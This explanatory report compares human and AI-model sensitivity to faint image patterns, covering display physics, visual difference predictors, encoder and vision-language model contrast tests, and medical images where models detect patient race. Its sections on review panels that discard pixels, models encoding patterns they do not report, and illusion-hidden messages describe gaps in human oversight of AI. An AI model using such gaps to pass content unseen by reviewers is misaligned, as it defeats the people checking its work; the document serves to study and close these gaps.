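In *ColorVideoVDP*, Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues (2024) added a grating of 4 cycles per degree to a photograph and calculated where people should see it. When their program used the contrast sensitivity function without masking, it greatly overestimated the grating's visibility in textured areas. Including masking lowered the predicted visibility there, while the grating remained clearly visible on a uniform grey bar at the bottom.

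Their masking formula works on normalised contrast, the contrast in each frequency band multiplied by the sensitivity to it, so that a value of 1 is at threshold on a plain background. The visible difference between a test image and a reference image is

$$D = \frac{\left|C'_{\text{test}}-C'_{\text{ref}}\right|^{p}}{1+C_{\text{mask}}}$$

where *C*mask grows with the contrast that both images share in the surrounding area, and *p* is about 2.26. On a plain background *C*mask is zero, and a difference of 1 gives *D* = 1. If nearby texture raises *C*mask to 3, the difference has to be about 1.8 times as large to give the same result.

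Brightness texture does little to hide colour differences, although colour patterns strongly mask brightness patterns. In the example photograph, a red–green grating and a brightness grating were equally visible on the grey bar, but the red–green grating was more visible in the texture. So a reviewer may notice a slight colour cast in foliage but miss a brightness change there. Weak background patterns can make a signal easier to detect, an effect that Mantiuk and colleagues' formula does not capture.

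Thresholds measured on plain backgrounds usually overestimate what people will notice in natural images, because texture can hide changes. A change below the threshold on a plain background will probably be even harder to see against texture, but someone still has to check whether the picture masks a change above it.

### Programs that predict visible differences

ColorVideoVDP is a visual difference predictor, a program that compares two versions of an image or video and estimates how different they look to people. It first calculates the light that would come from each pixel on a given monitor, including reflections from the room. It then splits this light into brightness and colour channels, and each channel into bands of spatial frequency. It weights every band using castleCSF, applies masking, and combines the remaining differences into a single score, in which the largest differences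 count most.

The score is measured in just-objectionable differences (JODs) and falls from 10, which means the images are identical. A drop of 1 JOD means that 75% of people would pick the better version in a side-by-side comparison. At a score of 9.5, about 63% would pick the original, compared with 50% for identical images. Anyone who assumes that changes scoring above 9 are invisible will therefore miss some that people can detect.

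Mantiuk and colleagues tuned the program to people's judgements. In one of their experiments, 77 people compared versions of 14 videos with eight kinds of display fault, such as blur and colour fringes. The team tested the program on scenes kept out of the tuning and on three separate collections, one with more than 10,000 distorted images. The program had the lowest overall error of the metrics they compared, and VMAF, a widely used video quality metric, came second. Removing either the CSF or masking made the predictions much worse.

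Predictors also match laboratory data on masking. The older predictor HDR-VDP-2 reproduced a classic set of masking thresholds with an error of 2 decibels, or a factor of about 1.26, according to HDR-VDP's *Metric fitting results*. The researchers read those thresholds from a graph of one observer's results, so the close fit does not show how well HDR-VDP-2 would predict other people's thresholds.

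For oversight, ColorVideoVDP is most useful to someone who has both versions of an image, such as an auditor who wants to confirm that an alteration is hard to see. It cannot show whether a reviewer who has only one version would suspect anything. If the butterfly photograph is shifted by two pixels, the program will find differences along every sharp edge, but the shifted picture looks ordinary on its own. Mantiuk and colleagues did not train the program's maps of where the differences lie, and the program does not model which objects attract attention.

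### How a monitor changes the picture

An image file stores grey levels, usually from 0 to 255 for each colour, and the monitor converts them to light along a curve, often called gamma. Under sRGB, the usual standard for web images, level 128 produces about 22% of the light of white, not half. The curve puts more of the levels in the dark tones, where a given step in light looks larger.

The luminance that reaches the viewer is roughly

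$$L = (L_{\text{peak}}-L_{\text{black}})\,E(v)+L_{\text{black}}+\frac{k_{\text{refl}}\,E_{\text{amb}}}{\pi}$$

where *E*(*v*) is the gamma curve for pixel value *v*, scaled from 0 to 1. The last term is room light reflected from the screen. *E*amb is the illumination in lux, and *k*refl is the share of it that the screen reflects. Mantiuk and colleagues give typical values of 0.5–1.5% for matt screens and 1–5% for glossy ones.

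Reflections add the same light to bright and dark stripes, which lowers the contrast. Take 4 cpd stripes that alternate between levels 10 and 11, deep in the shadows, on a monitor with a white of 200 cd/m² and a black of 0.2 cd/m²:

| Viewing conditions | Contrast at the eye | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 500 lux, matt screen reflecting 1% | 1.3% | 0.88% |
| 500 lux, glossy screen reflecting 5% | 0.35% | 0.59% |

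The same stripes are almost three times the threshold in the dark room and well below it on the glossy screen in a bright office. The model receives the same file in all three cases. *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges* explains that radiologists traditionally worked in dark rooms because early medical displays were dim and reflective. Many people who review AI outputs work on ordinary computers in ordinary rooms, so employers could make some shadow detail visible just by moving a lamp.

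### One grey level is not always invisible

People can sometimes see a change of a single grey level. In 8-bit sRGB, levels 128 and 129 produce 21.59% and 21.95% of the light of white, so stripes that alternate between them have a contrast of about 0.84%. On the 200 cd/m² monitor in a dark room, the stripes have an average luminance of about 43 cd/m², where the threshold at 4 cycles per degree is 0.42%. Their contrast is twice that threshold, and because they have hard edges, the contrast of their fundamental is about 2.6 times the threshold.

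Whether people can see the stripes depends on their width. By the calculated thresholds above, a one-level difference at 20 cpd is about 30% too weak to see. At 0.5 cpd the fundamental has only half the contrast it needs, although the edges between the stripes may still show as faint lines, familiar as banding in pictures of clear skies. The stripes are clearly visible only on a smooth background, since texture can mask them.

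Cai and colleagues had the same problem when they tested image encoders on faint patterns. Rounding the patterns to 8 bits often introduced errors larger than human detection thresholds, so they changed the encoders to accept unrounded numbers. At medium grey, a smooth grating at the human threshold spans only about half a grey level from its darkest to its lightest point, so an 8-bit file cannot represent it accurately.

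### The DICOM greyscale standard

Hospitals need a faint shadow on an X-ray to look much the same on every screen. DICOM, the main technical standard for medical images, therefore includes a greyscale curve that spaces grey levels by how different they look. The unit is the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change in brightness that an average observer can see in a test pattern, here a two-degree square of stripes at 4 cycles per degree. The committee started at 0.05 cd/m² and used Barten's model of human contrast sensitivity to calculate each one-JND step. The curve reaches about 4,000 cd/m² at level 1,023, which is brighter than the light-boxes that radiologists use to read mammograms on film.

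A monitor that runs from 0.2 to 200 cd/m² covers about 549 just-noticeable differences (JNDs) in a dark room. Its 8-bit levels give it only 255 steps, so each step spans about 2.15 JNDs if the monitor follows the DICOM curve. Under sRGB the steps are uneven, spanning about 2.8 JNDs near black, 2.0 at medium grey and 1.3 near white.

Sund, Båth and colleagues (2007), in *A comparison between 8-bit and 10-bit luminance resolution*, tested the DICOM curve against real observers. With the observers' eyes adapted to 20 cd/m², the detection threshold was 1.11 JNDs for a test pattern at 1.8 cd/m² and 1.06 JNDs for one at 350 cd/m², which is good agreement for a simple pattern. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that observers also do better with real images on displays that follow the curve than on uncalibrated ones.

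The committee calls its test pattern "academic" and says that no single curve can make every detail in a complex image equally visible. The standard covers only greyscale. An organisation that calibrates its reviewers' monitors will make images look more consistent across them, but it will not know which details a given reviewer can see.

### Do more grey levels help people read images?

One 8-bit step can exceed the human threshold, so a display with finer steps should show more. Researchers have tested this mostly with radiologists looking for lung nodules, small round growths that can be early cancers.

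In *Does display bitdepth influence observer performance*, six radiologists read 100 chest X-rays, half of them with nodules, on two displays calibrated to the DICOM standard. The displays were identical except that one had 8-bit greyscale and the other 11-bit, or 2,048 grey levels. Accuracy was essentially the same on both.

In *Influence of 8-bit vs. 11-bit digital displays on observer performance*, Krupinski, Siddiqui and colleagues ran a larger version at three sites, with displays from three manufacturers and six radiologists at each site. The average AUC was 0.828 with 8 bits and 0.825 with 11. But the radiologists finished significantly faster on the 11-bit displays, so the extra levels may have made the search easier without changing what they found.

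Other results are less reassuring. In the pilot study *Evaluation of 8 bits versus 11 bits softcopy displays* (2005), untrained observers viewed a medical image with simple shapes such as disks added to it. They could miss subtle shapes or see false contours, depending on the strength of the shape and the noise. Badano (2008), in *Quantization Errors in Radiology*, used a computer model of an observer. Rounding reduced the model's AUC by 0.02 to 0.06, with a significant loss at 8 bits and almost none at 16. Human readers using a prototype display also made more correct decisions with 16-bit images than with 8-bit versions, by 6.5 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of that estimate was 4.8 points, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

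Noise probably explains much of the disagreement. Rounding to whole grey levels adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 levels. If an X-ray already has noise of 4 levels per pixel, the total rises only to 4.01, and anatomy such as ribs and blood vessels further masks small steps. Rounding matters much more in a smooth, clean image, where nothing hides the steps and a pattern smaller than half a level can disappear. An expensive monitor would therefore help little with reviewing noisy photographs, but might help more with computer-drawn graphics that have soft gradients.

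Extra bits can also preserve detail as an image is processed and displayed. To keep faint differences in stain visible on microscope slides, *Display performance and standards for primary digital pathology sign-out* recommends 10 bits per colour throughout, mainly because scanning, compression, colour conversion and display can each add a rounding error.

A reviewer and a model have the same grey levels to work with if both receive the same 8-bit JPEG, but not if the model reads the original medical data. A CT scan has 4,096 grey levels, while people can distinguish perhaps 700–900 and the usual diagnostic display shows 256, according to *Pixel-Level Deep Segmentation*. Showing the full range on such a display merges 16 levels into each shade, so radiologists choose a narrower range, or window. A 400-level window merges only one or two levels into each shade, but everything outside it appears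 pure black or white. A model that reads the stored values receives all 4,096 levels at once.

### Pixels the reviewer never gets

A screen also limits how fine a pattern it can show, because one cycle needs at least two pixels. The number of pixels per degree depends on the viewing distance. On a 96-dpi screen, each pixel is 0.265 mm wide, which at 60 cm gives

$$\frac{1}{2\arctan\left(0.1323/600\right)} \approx 40\text{ pixels per degree}$$

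with the angle in degrees. Nothing finer than 20 cpd can appear on this screen at this distance, although people can see high-contrast stripes well beyond that. Sharper screens have more room. Cai and colleagues assumed 60 pixels per degree as typical of modern monitors, and Mantiuk and colleagues ran their experiment at 77.

Leaning in from 60 cm to 30 cm halves the spatial frequency of everything on the screen. Stripes one pixel wide go from 20 to 10 cycles per degree, where the eye is much more sensitive, so a pattern that was too faint may become visible. Enlarging the picture has the same effect. Neither can recover detail that the software has already discarded.

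Review software often discards much of an image's detail. Suppose a reviewer checks a screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels in a panel 960 pixels wide. The software shrinks the image by a factor of four in each direction, so the panel shows one pixel for every sixteen in the file. If the software averages each block of sixteen, a single pixel that is 8 levels too bright shifts the result by half a level, which rounding may remove. Averaging also turns alternating stripes one pixel wide into flat grey, however strong their contrast.

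Multimodal models resize images too, but by different rules. Any loss comes from shrinking the image before it is cut into patches, because the cutting itself discards nothing. By default, GPT-6 Astra would probably receive the whole screenshot at full size. Claude's standard setting reduced the scanned A4 page described earlier to about 1.2 million pixels. If the same limit applies here, Claude would receive the screenshot at roughly 1,470 by 830 pixels.

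| | Image size | Total pixels | Finest stripes it can hold, in original pixels per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's panel | 960 × 540 | 0.5 million | 8 |
| Claude, standard setting (estimate) | 1,470 × 830 | 1.2 million | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default (probable) | 3,840 × 2,160 | 8.3 million | 2 |

Small print, thin lines and compression traces that the panel no longer shows could therefore still influence either model's answer. A model can also receive less detail than the panel shows. If its encoder accepted only 224 by 224 pixels, the size Cai and colleagues used in their tests, it would receive less than a tenth as many pixels as the panel displays.

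A model that receives more pixels does not necessarily use them, and its sensitivity to contrast can differ greatly from a person's. A reviewer who sees the screenshot shrunk to fit the small panel cannot check whether the model used the extra pixels. Viewing the screenshot at full size solves this problem, but the reviewer then has to scroll through sixteen views in the same panel to see all of it.

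## Contrast thresholds measured in models

Researchers find a person's contrast threshold by showing them patterns and recording their answers. With a model, researchers can also examine its internal activations, and their estimate of its sensitivity depends heavily on where they measure it.

### Three ways to read a threshold

Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, gave 240 pretrained networks the same two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test that people take. A network that only recognises objects cannot report whether an image contains a grating (a pattern of stripes), so they trained a classifier to detect gratings from each network's features, the numbers it computes from an image. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that networks built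 for low-level vision tasks had the most human-like contrast sensitivity curves.

When a trained classifier performs well, the model's features contain the pattern, though the rest of the model may never use it. Poor performance is harder to interpret, because a classifier that is too simple or has too few training examples can miss a pattern that is present.

Researchers can avoid the training by measuring how far apart an encoder's features are for a patterned image and a blank one, as in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021), which studied networks that compress images and rebuild them. But an encoder normally gives the same numbers for the same image every time, so any difference is detectable in principle, and researchers have to decide how large a distance counts as detection. A single overall distance can also hide a change in a few features that the model relies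 on heavily.

Researchers can also ask the model whether it sees a pattern. This tests the whole system and is usually the only option for outsiders studying closed models. But the answer depends on how the question is worded and how readily the model answers yes.

| Method | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | The features contain the pattern | Whether the model uses it |
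| Feature distance | The pattern changes the features | Small changes that matter a lot |
| Asking | The model can report the pattern | Information it has but does not report |

### Distances inside image encoders

Cai and colleagues used the distance method in their tests of encoders on faint patterns. They treated each set of features as a long arrow and measured the angle between the arrows for the test image (*F*T) and the reference image (*F*R):

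$$S_{\text{ac}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\|F_T\|\,\|F_R\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 between arrows that point the same way and 0.5 between arrows at right angles. The team tried other distance measures and kept the angle because it agreed best with human data, so the results may overstate how closely the encoders resemble humans.

Six of the nine tests covered detection on a plain background, using brightness stripes, band-limited noise (random texture of roughly one fineness), two kinds of colour stripes, and patterns of varying luminance and size. Two others covered masking, and in the last, the researchers looked for the contrast at which stripes of different fineness produced equally strong responses. People see clearly visible stripes as having much the same contrast whether they are coarse or fine, but only some encoders came close to this.

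The encoders generally responded less to low contrast than people do, and their responses varied irregularly with spatial frequency. They also lost sensitivity faster than people in dark images. The researchers suggest this is because the training photographs were mostly well exposed and held little detail in the shadows. The encoders matched human vision best on masking, perhaps because natural photographs are full of overlapping textures but rarely contain a faint pattern on a blank background. DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions, was the most human-like overall.

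To score detection and masking, Cai and colleagues tested each encoder at multiples of the human contrast threshold, from half to twice, at many points along the human curve. The score measures how closely the ranking of the encoder's responses matches the ranking of those multiples, and 1 is a perfect match. In the table below, OpenCLIP is a family of encoders trained to match pictures to captions, and ColorVideoVDP is the visual difference predictor described earlier.

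| Test | No encoder | DINOv2 (8 versions) | OpenCLIP (14 versions) | ColorVideoVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness stripes | 0.47 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.34–0.59 | 0.55 |
| Band-limited noise | 0.46 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.23–0.66 | 0.78 |
| Varying luminance | 0.42 | 0.49–0.57 | 0.11–0.57 | 0.90 |
| Masking by stripes | 0.51 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.35–0.88 | 0.74 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.46–0.96 | 0.76 |

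The "no encoder" column presumably comes from comparing the pixels directly. The study's 45 models seem to include this baseline and ColorVideoVDP, which leaves 43 encoders. Only nine of them beat the baseline on brightness stripes. The score is a crude measure for that test, since even ColorVideoVDP, which has the human contrast sensitivity function built in, reached only 0.55. The masking results are more convincing. All eight versions of DINOv2 beat the baseline on both masking tests, and seven also beat ColorVideoVDP on both.

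Knowing which encoder a model uses is not enough to predict its behaviour. Two versions of OpenCLIP with the same architecture but different training data scored 0.40 and 0.88 on masking by stripes.

The scores compare an encoder's pattern of responses with human thresholds but do not measure the encoder's own threshold. For some encoders, the computed difference was exactly zero for most patterns near the human threshold. These zeros may be due to rounding, because in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic this formula rounds angles below about a hundredth of a degree to zero. A classifier trained on the same features might still detect the patterns.

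### Asking models whether they see a pattern

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested eight small open models, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA, on images containing band-limited noise. The images were 256 pixels square, and the noise had one of 160 contrasts from 0 to 80%. For each combination of spatial frequency, contrast and question wording, the models answered a yes-or-no question about ten different images.

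There were 25 wordings. The basic one was "Is there a pattern on the image?", and others replaced "pattern" with words such as "motif" or added "visible" or "detectable". For each frequency and wording, the researchers fitted a Weibull curve to the share of yes answers:

$$P(c) = 1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^\beta}$$

Here *c* is the contrast, α sets the position of the curve and β sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast that gives 50% yes answers, which is α(ln 2)^(1/β). Averaging the resulting sensitivities over the wordings gives each model's contrast sensitivity function.

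No model matched the human curve in both shape and height. Correlations with it ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so a bigger model was not necessarily more human-like. The root mean square error, a measure of the typical gap in sensitivity, ranged from about 110 for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 132. Most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones.

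Two of the models whose curves were closest in shape to the human curve, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2.5-8B, also had the largest errors, at 131.6 each. Two other models had errors within a point of that. This clustering suggests that the error has a ceiling. If a model's sensitivity is close to zero everywhere, its error is about equal to the root-mean-square height of the human curve, and lowering its sensitivity further would hardly change the error. A model's curve can therefore correlate highly with the human curve even if the model reports hardly any of the faint patterns people see.

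The question's wording had a large effect, especially on the InternVL2.5 models. LLaVA's answers were more stable. Some of the variation is reasonable, because "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a design on the image?" are slightly different questions that people might also answer differently.

Averaging over wordings can also produce a curve that few of the individual wordings gave. In the team's smaller, earlier study, *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models* (2025), LLaVA's averaged curve had a correlation of 0.70 with the human curve, but the correlations calculated separately for each wording averaged −0.24. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the two figures were 0.85 and −0.24. A few wordings with very low thresholds could explain these differences, because sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, so those wordings would dominate the averaged curve. The journal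 version of the later study, *Contrast sensitivity in multimodal large language models* (2026), still concludes that results depend strongly on wording.

The curves helped to predict mistakes. The researchers altered photographs of about ten kinds of object by either adding noise at one spatial frequency or filtering that frequency out, keeping the total change to the pixels constant. In the results they present, the two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where they were most sensitive, and noise reduced accuracy more than filtering did. This could help an auditor decide which disturbances to try first. But both models come from one family, and some frequencies may matter more for recognising objects regardless of the viewer. A model whose sensitivity peaks at a different frequency would be a better test.

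### What a "yes" threshold leaves out

The contrast at which a model answers yes half the time depends on both its sensitivity and its criterion for answering yes. Suppose d′ grows in proportion to contrast, at the same rate, in two models. The first answers yes to 2.3% of blank images and the second to 31%. The first reaches 50% yes answers when d′ is 2, and the second when d′ is only 0.5. The first model would therefore seem four times less sensitive only because its criterion is stricter.

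The Weibull formula makes this worse because it sets the rate of yes answers to blank images at zero. The fitted curve therefore cannot include false alarms, although they could be counted because the lowest of the 160 contrasts was zero.

The contrast steps were also too coarse to measure very high sensitivity. They were about 0.5 percentage points apart, so the faintest pattern corresponds to a sensitivity of 199 and the next faintest to 99. Values above 199 come from extending the fitted curve beyond the tested contrasts. Human sensitivity reaches about 241 in the earlier calculation for a medium-grey screen, so an excellent human observer would exceed the tested range.

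Rounding adds to the uncertainty. In an 8-bit file, a 0.5% pattern at medium grey either disappears or grows to a full level, depending on the average brightness. The unrounded numbers that Cai and colleagues used suit a study of the network itself, but anyone who wants to know how a model handles ordinary image files has to test it with them.

Spatial frequency also depends partly on an assumption, because a model has no viewing distance. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues assumed 64 pixels per degree, so a pattern with 16 pixels per cycle counts as 4 cpd. On the office monitor described earlier, with 40 pixels per degree, a reviewer would see the same pattern at 2.5 cpd. A different assumption shifts the whole model curve along the frequency axis relative to the human one, which changes both the correlation and the RMSE.

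Most importantly for oversight, a model that answers "no" may still encode the pattern. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested two caption-matching encoders, CLIP and SigLIP 2, by measuring whether each image matched a caption such as "A flat image" or "An image with a pattern" more closely. Both encoders were more sensitive than the chat models and had flatter curves. Chat models built on such encoders may therefore lose the pattern after the encoder or fail to report it. This comparison also has a criterion problem, because a general tendency to match images to "pattern" could lower the encoders' thresholds.

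*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity scored zero on a test with screenshots. The researchers then trained only the projector, which passes the encoder's output to the language model, on the format of the test. After that, the model named the software in 48 of 50 screenshots and transcribed about half the words in text it had not seen before. Since the encoder had not changed, it was already passing on the text when the model scored zero.

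### People and models on the same changes

In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared 20 models with 12 people. They altered images in levels of increasing strength and looked for the first level that each model or person noticed. Most types of change had 50 levels, and JPEG compression had 100. Noticing a change at a lower level means greater sensitivity.

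| Change | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 |
| Added noise | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 |
| Faint text watermark | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 |

People were far better than the models at noticing changes in contrast, noise and watermarks. Nearly everyone could see even the weakest blur, so the blur results can't show whether people or models were more sensitive. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported JPEG compression when it was lighter than people could notice, at a quality setting of about 60 for GPT-4o and 48 for people. Two large InternVL2.5 models also did slightly better than people on compression.

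People and models took different tests. The people looked for flicker as the image changed, which makes small differences much easier to see. A reviewer with only one version of the image would do worse, so the study probably overstates reviewers' advantage on contrast. The JPEG result is more notable because the models outperformed people even though people could use flicker.

The models received two images and answered whether there was a noticeable difference. In a pilot experiment with contrast changes too small for people to notice, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered yes 75% of the time, while the 72-billion-parameter version never did. The small model's answers more likely reflect a habit of answering yes than superhuman sensitivity, because in the main experiment, which had stricter checks on the answers, it needed a contrast change of level 36. Showing it pairs of identical images would settle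 the question.

A test can avoid a model's tendency to say yes by asking for something the model cannot get right by agreeing. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had four small open models read single words in progressively paler grey on white, and answer questions about longer passages in faint text with one wrong word printed in black. As the text got fainter, the models relied more on whatever stood out and gave more wrong answers. A reviewer who could still read the pale text would see that the answer was wrong, and the black word would suggest why.

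### Things people see and models miss

All of these contrast measurements were made on models that are now old or small. No published contrast sensitivity function appears to exist for any frontier model of 2026. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), the closest recent work, tested whether Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini could read which way symbols like those on an optician's chart pointed, not whether they could detect the symbols at low contrast.

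Recent models can miss things that people easily see. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images that each overlay two phrases, one spelled in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read 96.3% of the shaded phrases correctly at 512 by 512 pixels. Six GPT, Gemini and Claude models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read at most 1%, even after being told about the shading and asked to ignore the outlines.

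Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels removed the outlines, and the models then read 94–100% of the shaded phrases. So the shading was strong enough for the models, and the sharp outlines had interfered with reading it, much as in masking, although people could read both phrases. The human score may be slightly inflated because participants saw both sizes of each image, and anyone who read the small one first would have known what to look for.

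With the detailed instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned two phrases for nearly every large image, but the second was never completely right. Most of the models' second phrases were unrelated to the shading. A reviewer who had not noticed the shaded text might take such an answer as a sign that the model had read it.

AI-generated illusions produce the same kind of gap by hiding a word or symbol in the large-scale light and dark areas of an ordinary-looking scene. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) cites earlier work in which nine models, including GPT-4o, detected at most 10.2% of hidden hateful messages, even with prompts that mentioned illusions. Chen and Soydaner trained small extra networks to match features from an unchanged CLIP encoder to a library of known words and symbols. With the original pictures alone, this method reached 79.5% balanced accuracy, the average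 of its accuracy on harmful and harmless images. Adding blurred, high-contrast and outlined versions raised it to 93.2%.

The 79.5% result also suggests that an encoder can hold information that ordinary answers leave out. It is not a direct comparison, because the trained system had labelled examples and a list of possible messages. Filters without training reached only about 60%, so blurring the picture alone was not enough.

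Other failures have little to do with faintness. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that models' accuracy dropped sharply on cut or overlapping text that people still read easily. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 located marks on a grid far better when the marks were text characters than when they were plainly visible filled squares. The difference in F1, a score that penalises both missed and invented marks, was 34 points for Gemini and 54 for Claude.

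In all these cases the reviewer can see something that the model fails to use, so they have a good chance of catching the error. The cases also show that a model's contrast threshold on a blank background is a poor predictor of how it will interpret a complicated picture.

### A fair comparison

A fair test uses the same image files for the model and the human reviewer. The images should be small enough that the model's software does not resize them, and the reviewer should see them at one screen pixel per image pixel. The researcher should calibrate the monitor and record its brightness, the room light and the viewing distance. The researcher can then describe the pattern in pixels per cycle for both observers, and use the viewing distance to convert this to cycles per degree for the reviewer.

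The model and the human reviewer should both take a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test. Models can favour whichever image comes first, so each pair should appear in both orders. If a model handles pairs badly, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for its "yes" probabilities can replace 2AFC accuracy. Many current models can also run code to analyse an image. The researcher should turn this off or report it separately, because the test then measures a tool the reviewer does not have.

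Contrasts should be spaced by a constant ratio, such as 1.4, and start well below the human threshold. Patterns weaker than one grey level need dithering, a little random noise added before rounding so that the average brightness is correct. Every trial should use a new noise sample, since a model may give the same answer whenever it is shown the same image. If the true score at one contrast is 75%, the measured score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 100 trials and about 2 with 400.

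Model and human data should also be analyzed in the same way. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) does this for a model trained to judge which of two charts shows the stronger correlation. The researchers fitted Weibull curves to the model's answers, took the 75% point as the threshold, and refitted older human data with the same method before comparing the two. The model's thresholds were close to the human average.

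A researcher with access to the model's features should also train a classifier, or probe, on them and test it on new images. A second classifier trained on the raw pixels gives a comparison. If the pixel classifier does just as well, the encoder has preserved the pattern but not made it easier to find. Since the probe learns from labelled examples, the reviewers should get practice with feedback.

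The result is a sensitivity ratio at each spatial frequency *f*, where *S* is sensitivity and *T* is the threshold contrast:

$$R(f)=\frac{S_{\text{model}}(f)}{S_{\text{reviewer}}(f)}=\frac{T_{\text{reviewer}}(f)}{T_{\text{model}}(f)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the model detects fainter patterns than the reviewer. Ordinary differences between people are about a factor of 1.5, so a ratio between roughly 0.7 and 1.5 could reverse with another reviewer. The researcher should calculate one ratio from the model's answers and another from the probe. These invented figures, for a screen with 40 pixels per degree, show why both are needed:

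| Pixels per cycle | Reviewer's threshold | Model's answers | Ratio | Probe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5 | 0.2% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.25 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.75% | 2 | 0.1% | 15 |

At 10 pixels per cycle, the model needs four times as much contrast as the reviewer to report the pattern, but the probe detects the pattern in the model's features at a quarter of the reviewer's threshold. Patterns too faint for the reviewer to see could therefore influence the model's answers to other questions, even though its reports alone would suggest that the reviewer can see everything that matters.

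## Medical images: patient traits that models find and experts miss

Neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray and a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, often very accurately, although radiologists and ophthalmologists do not expect to learn these traits from such images. People who cite these results often merge three claims: that the image contains the information, that diagnostic models use it, and that it is too faint for people to see. Researchers have strong evidence for the first claim, but they know much less about whether diagnostic models use the information or whether people could learn to see it.

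### Predicting race from X-rays and scans

Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race. The paper treats race as a social, political and legal category, distinct from genetic ancestry. Three of the nine datasets were collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and a set from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). The others contained chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of necks and hands.

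The chest X-ray models distinguished Asian, Black and White patients. The others distinguished only Black and White patients, because those datasets had too few Asian patients. The models reached these AUCs:

| Images | New patients, same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | – |
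| Hand X-rays | 0.87 | – |

A chest X-ray model trained on one of three collections worked almost as well on the other two, so it had not learned only the practices of one X-ray department. But all three collections came from American hospitals, and the model could still have relied on practices those hospitals share.

### Body size, disease and bone density

The team then tested how well race could be predicted from traits that differ on average between racial groups. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55. Breast density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms. A list of each patient's diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.52–0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. The image models also predicted race with an AUC of 0.91–0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

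Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average than White patients. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so the team capped brightness at 60% of the maximum, which made the brightest areas uniform. New models trained on these images still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 on CheXpert. However, the team could not check whether some information about bone remained in the images.

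The AUC fell to 0.75 when the team trained a model on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases, a result less consistent with the others. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and a smaller training set could explain the drop. Disease might also contribute more than the other tests suggest. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many weak differences could add up, but they could not identify any feature that explained the models' accuracy.

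### Filtered, noisy and cropped images

To locate the signal, the team split MIMIC-CXR images into their spatial frequencies, deleted some of them and trained new models on what remained. A low-pass filter keeps coarse structure and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Each filter's cutoff was a circle in the frequency plane, and a wider circle includes finer patterns.

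With the low-pass filter, accuracy stayed high until the circle shrank to a diameter of about 10. At that size, a 224-pixel image keeps only patterns with up to five cycles across the whole picture and looks heavily blurred. With the high-pass filter, accuracy stayed high up to a diameter of 100, which leaves only detail finer than 50 cycles across the picture, or about 4.5 pixels per cycle. The radiologists on the team could not tell that these images were X-rays.

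An earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, gives more detail. A narrow band of fine patterns, with three to four pixels per cycle, was enough for an AUC of 0.75. Shrinking the images had surprisingly little effect at first:

| Image size in pixels | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| 160 × 160 | 0.95–0.96 |
| 80 × 80 | 0.90–0.92 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.78–0.79 |
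| 8 × 8 | 0.68–0.72 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.63–0.66 |

The published paper also reports AUCs of 0.74–0.80 for noisy images and 0.64–0.72 for blurred ones. In these tests the team altered only the test images, so part of the drop may reflect the model's lack of training on such images rather than a loss of information.

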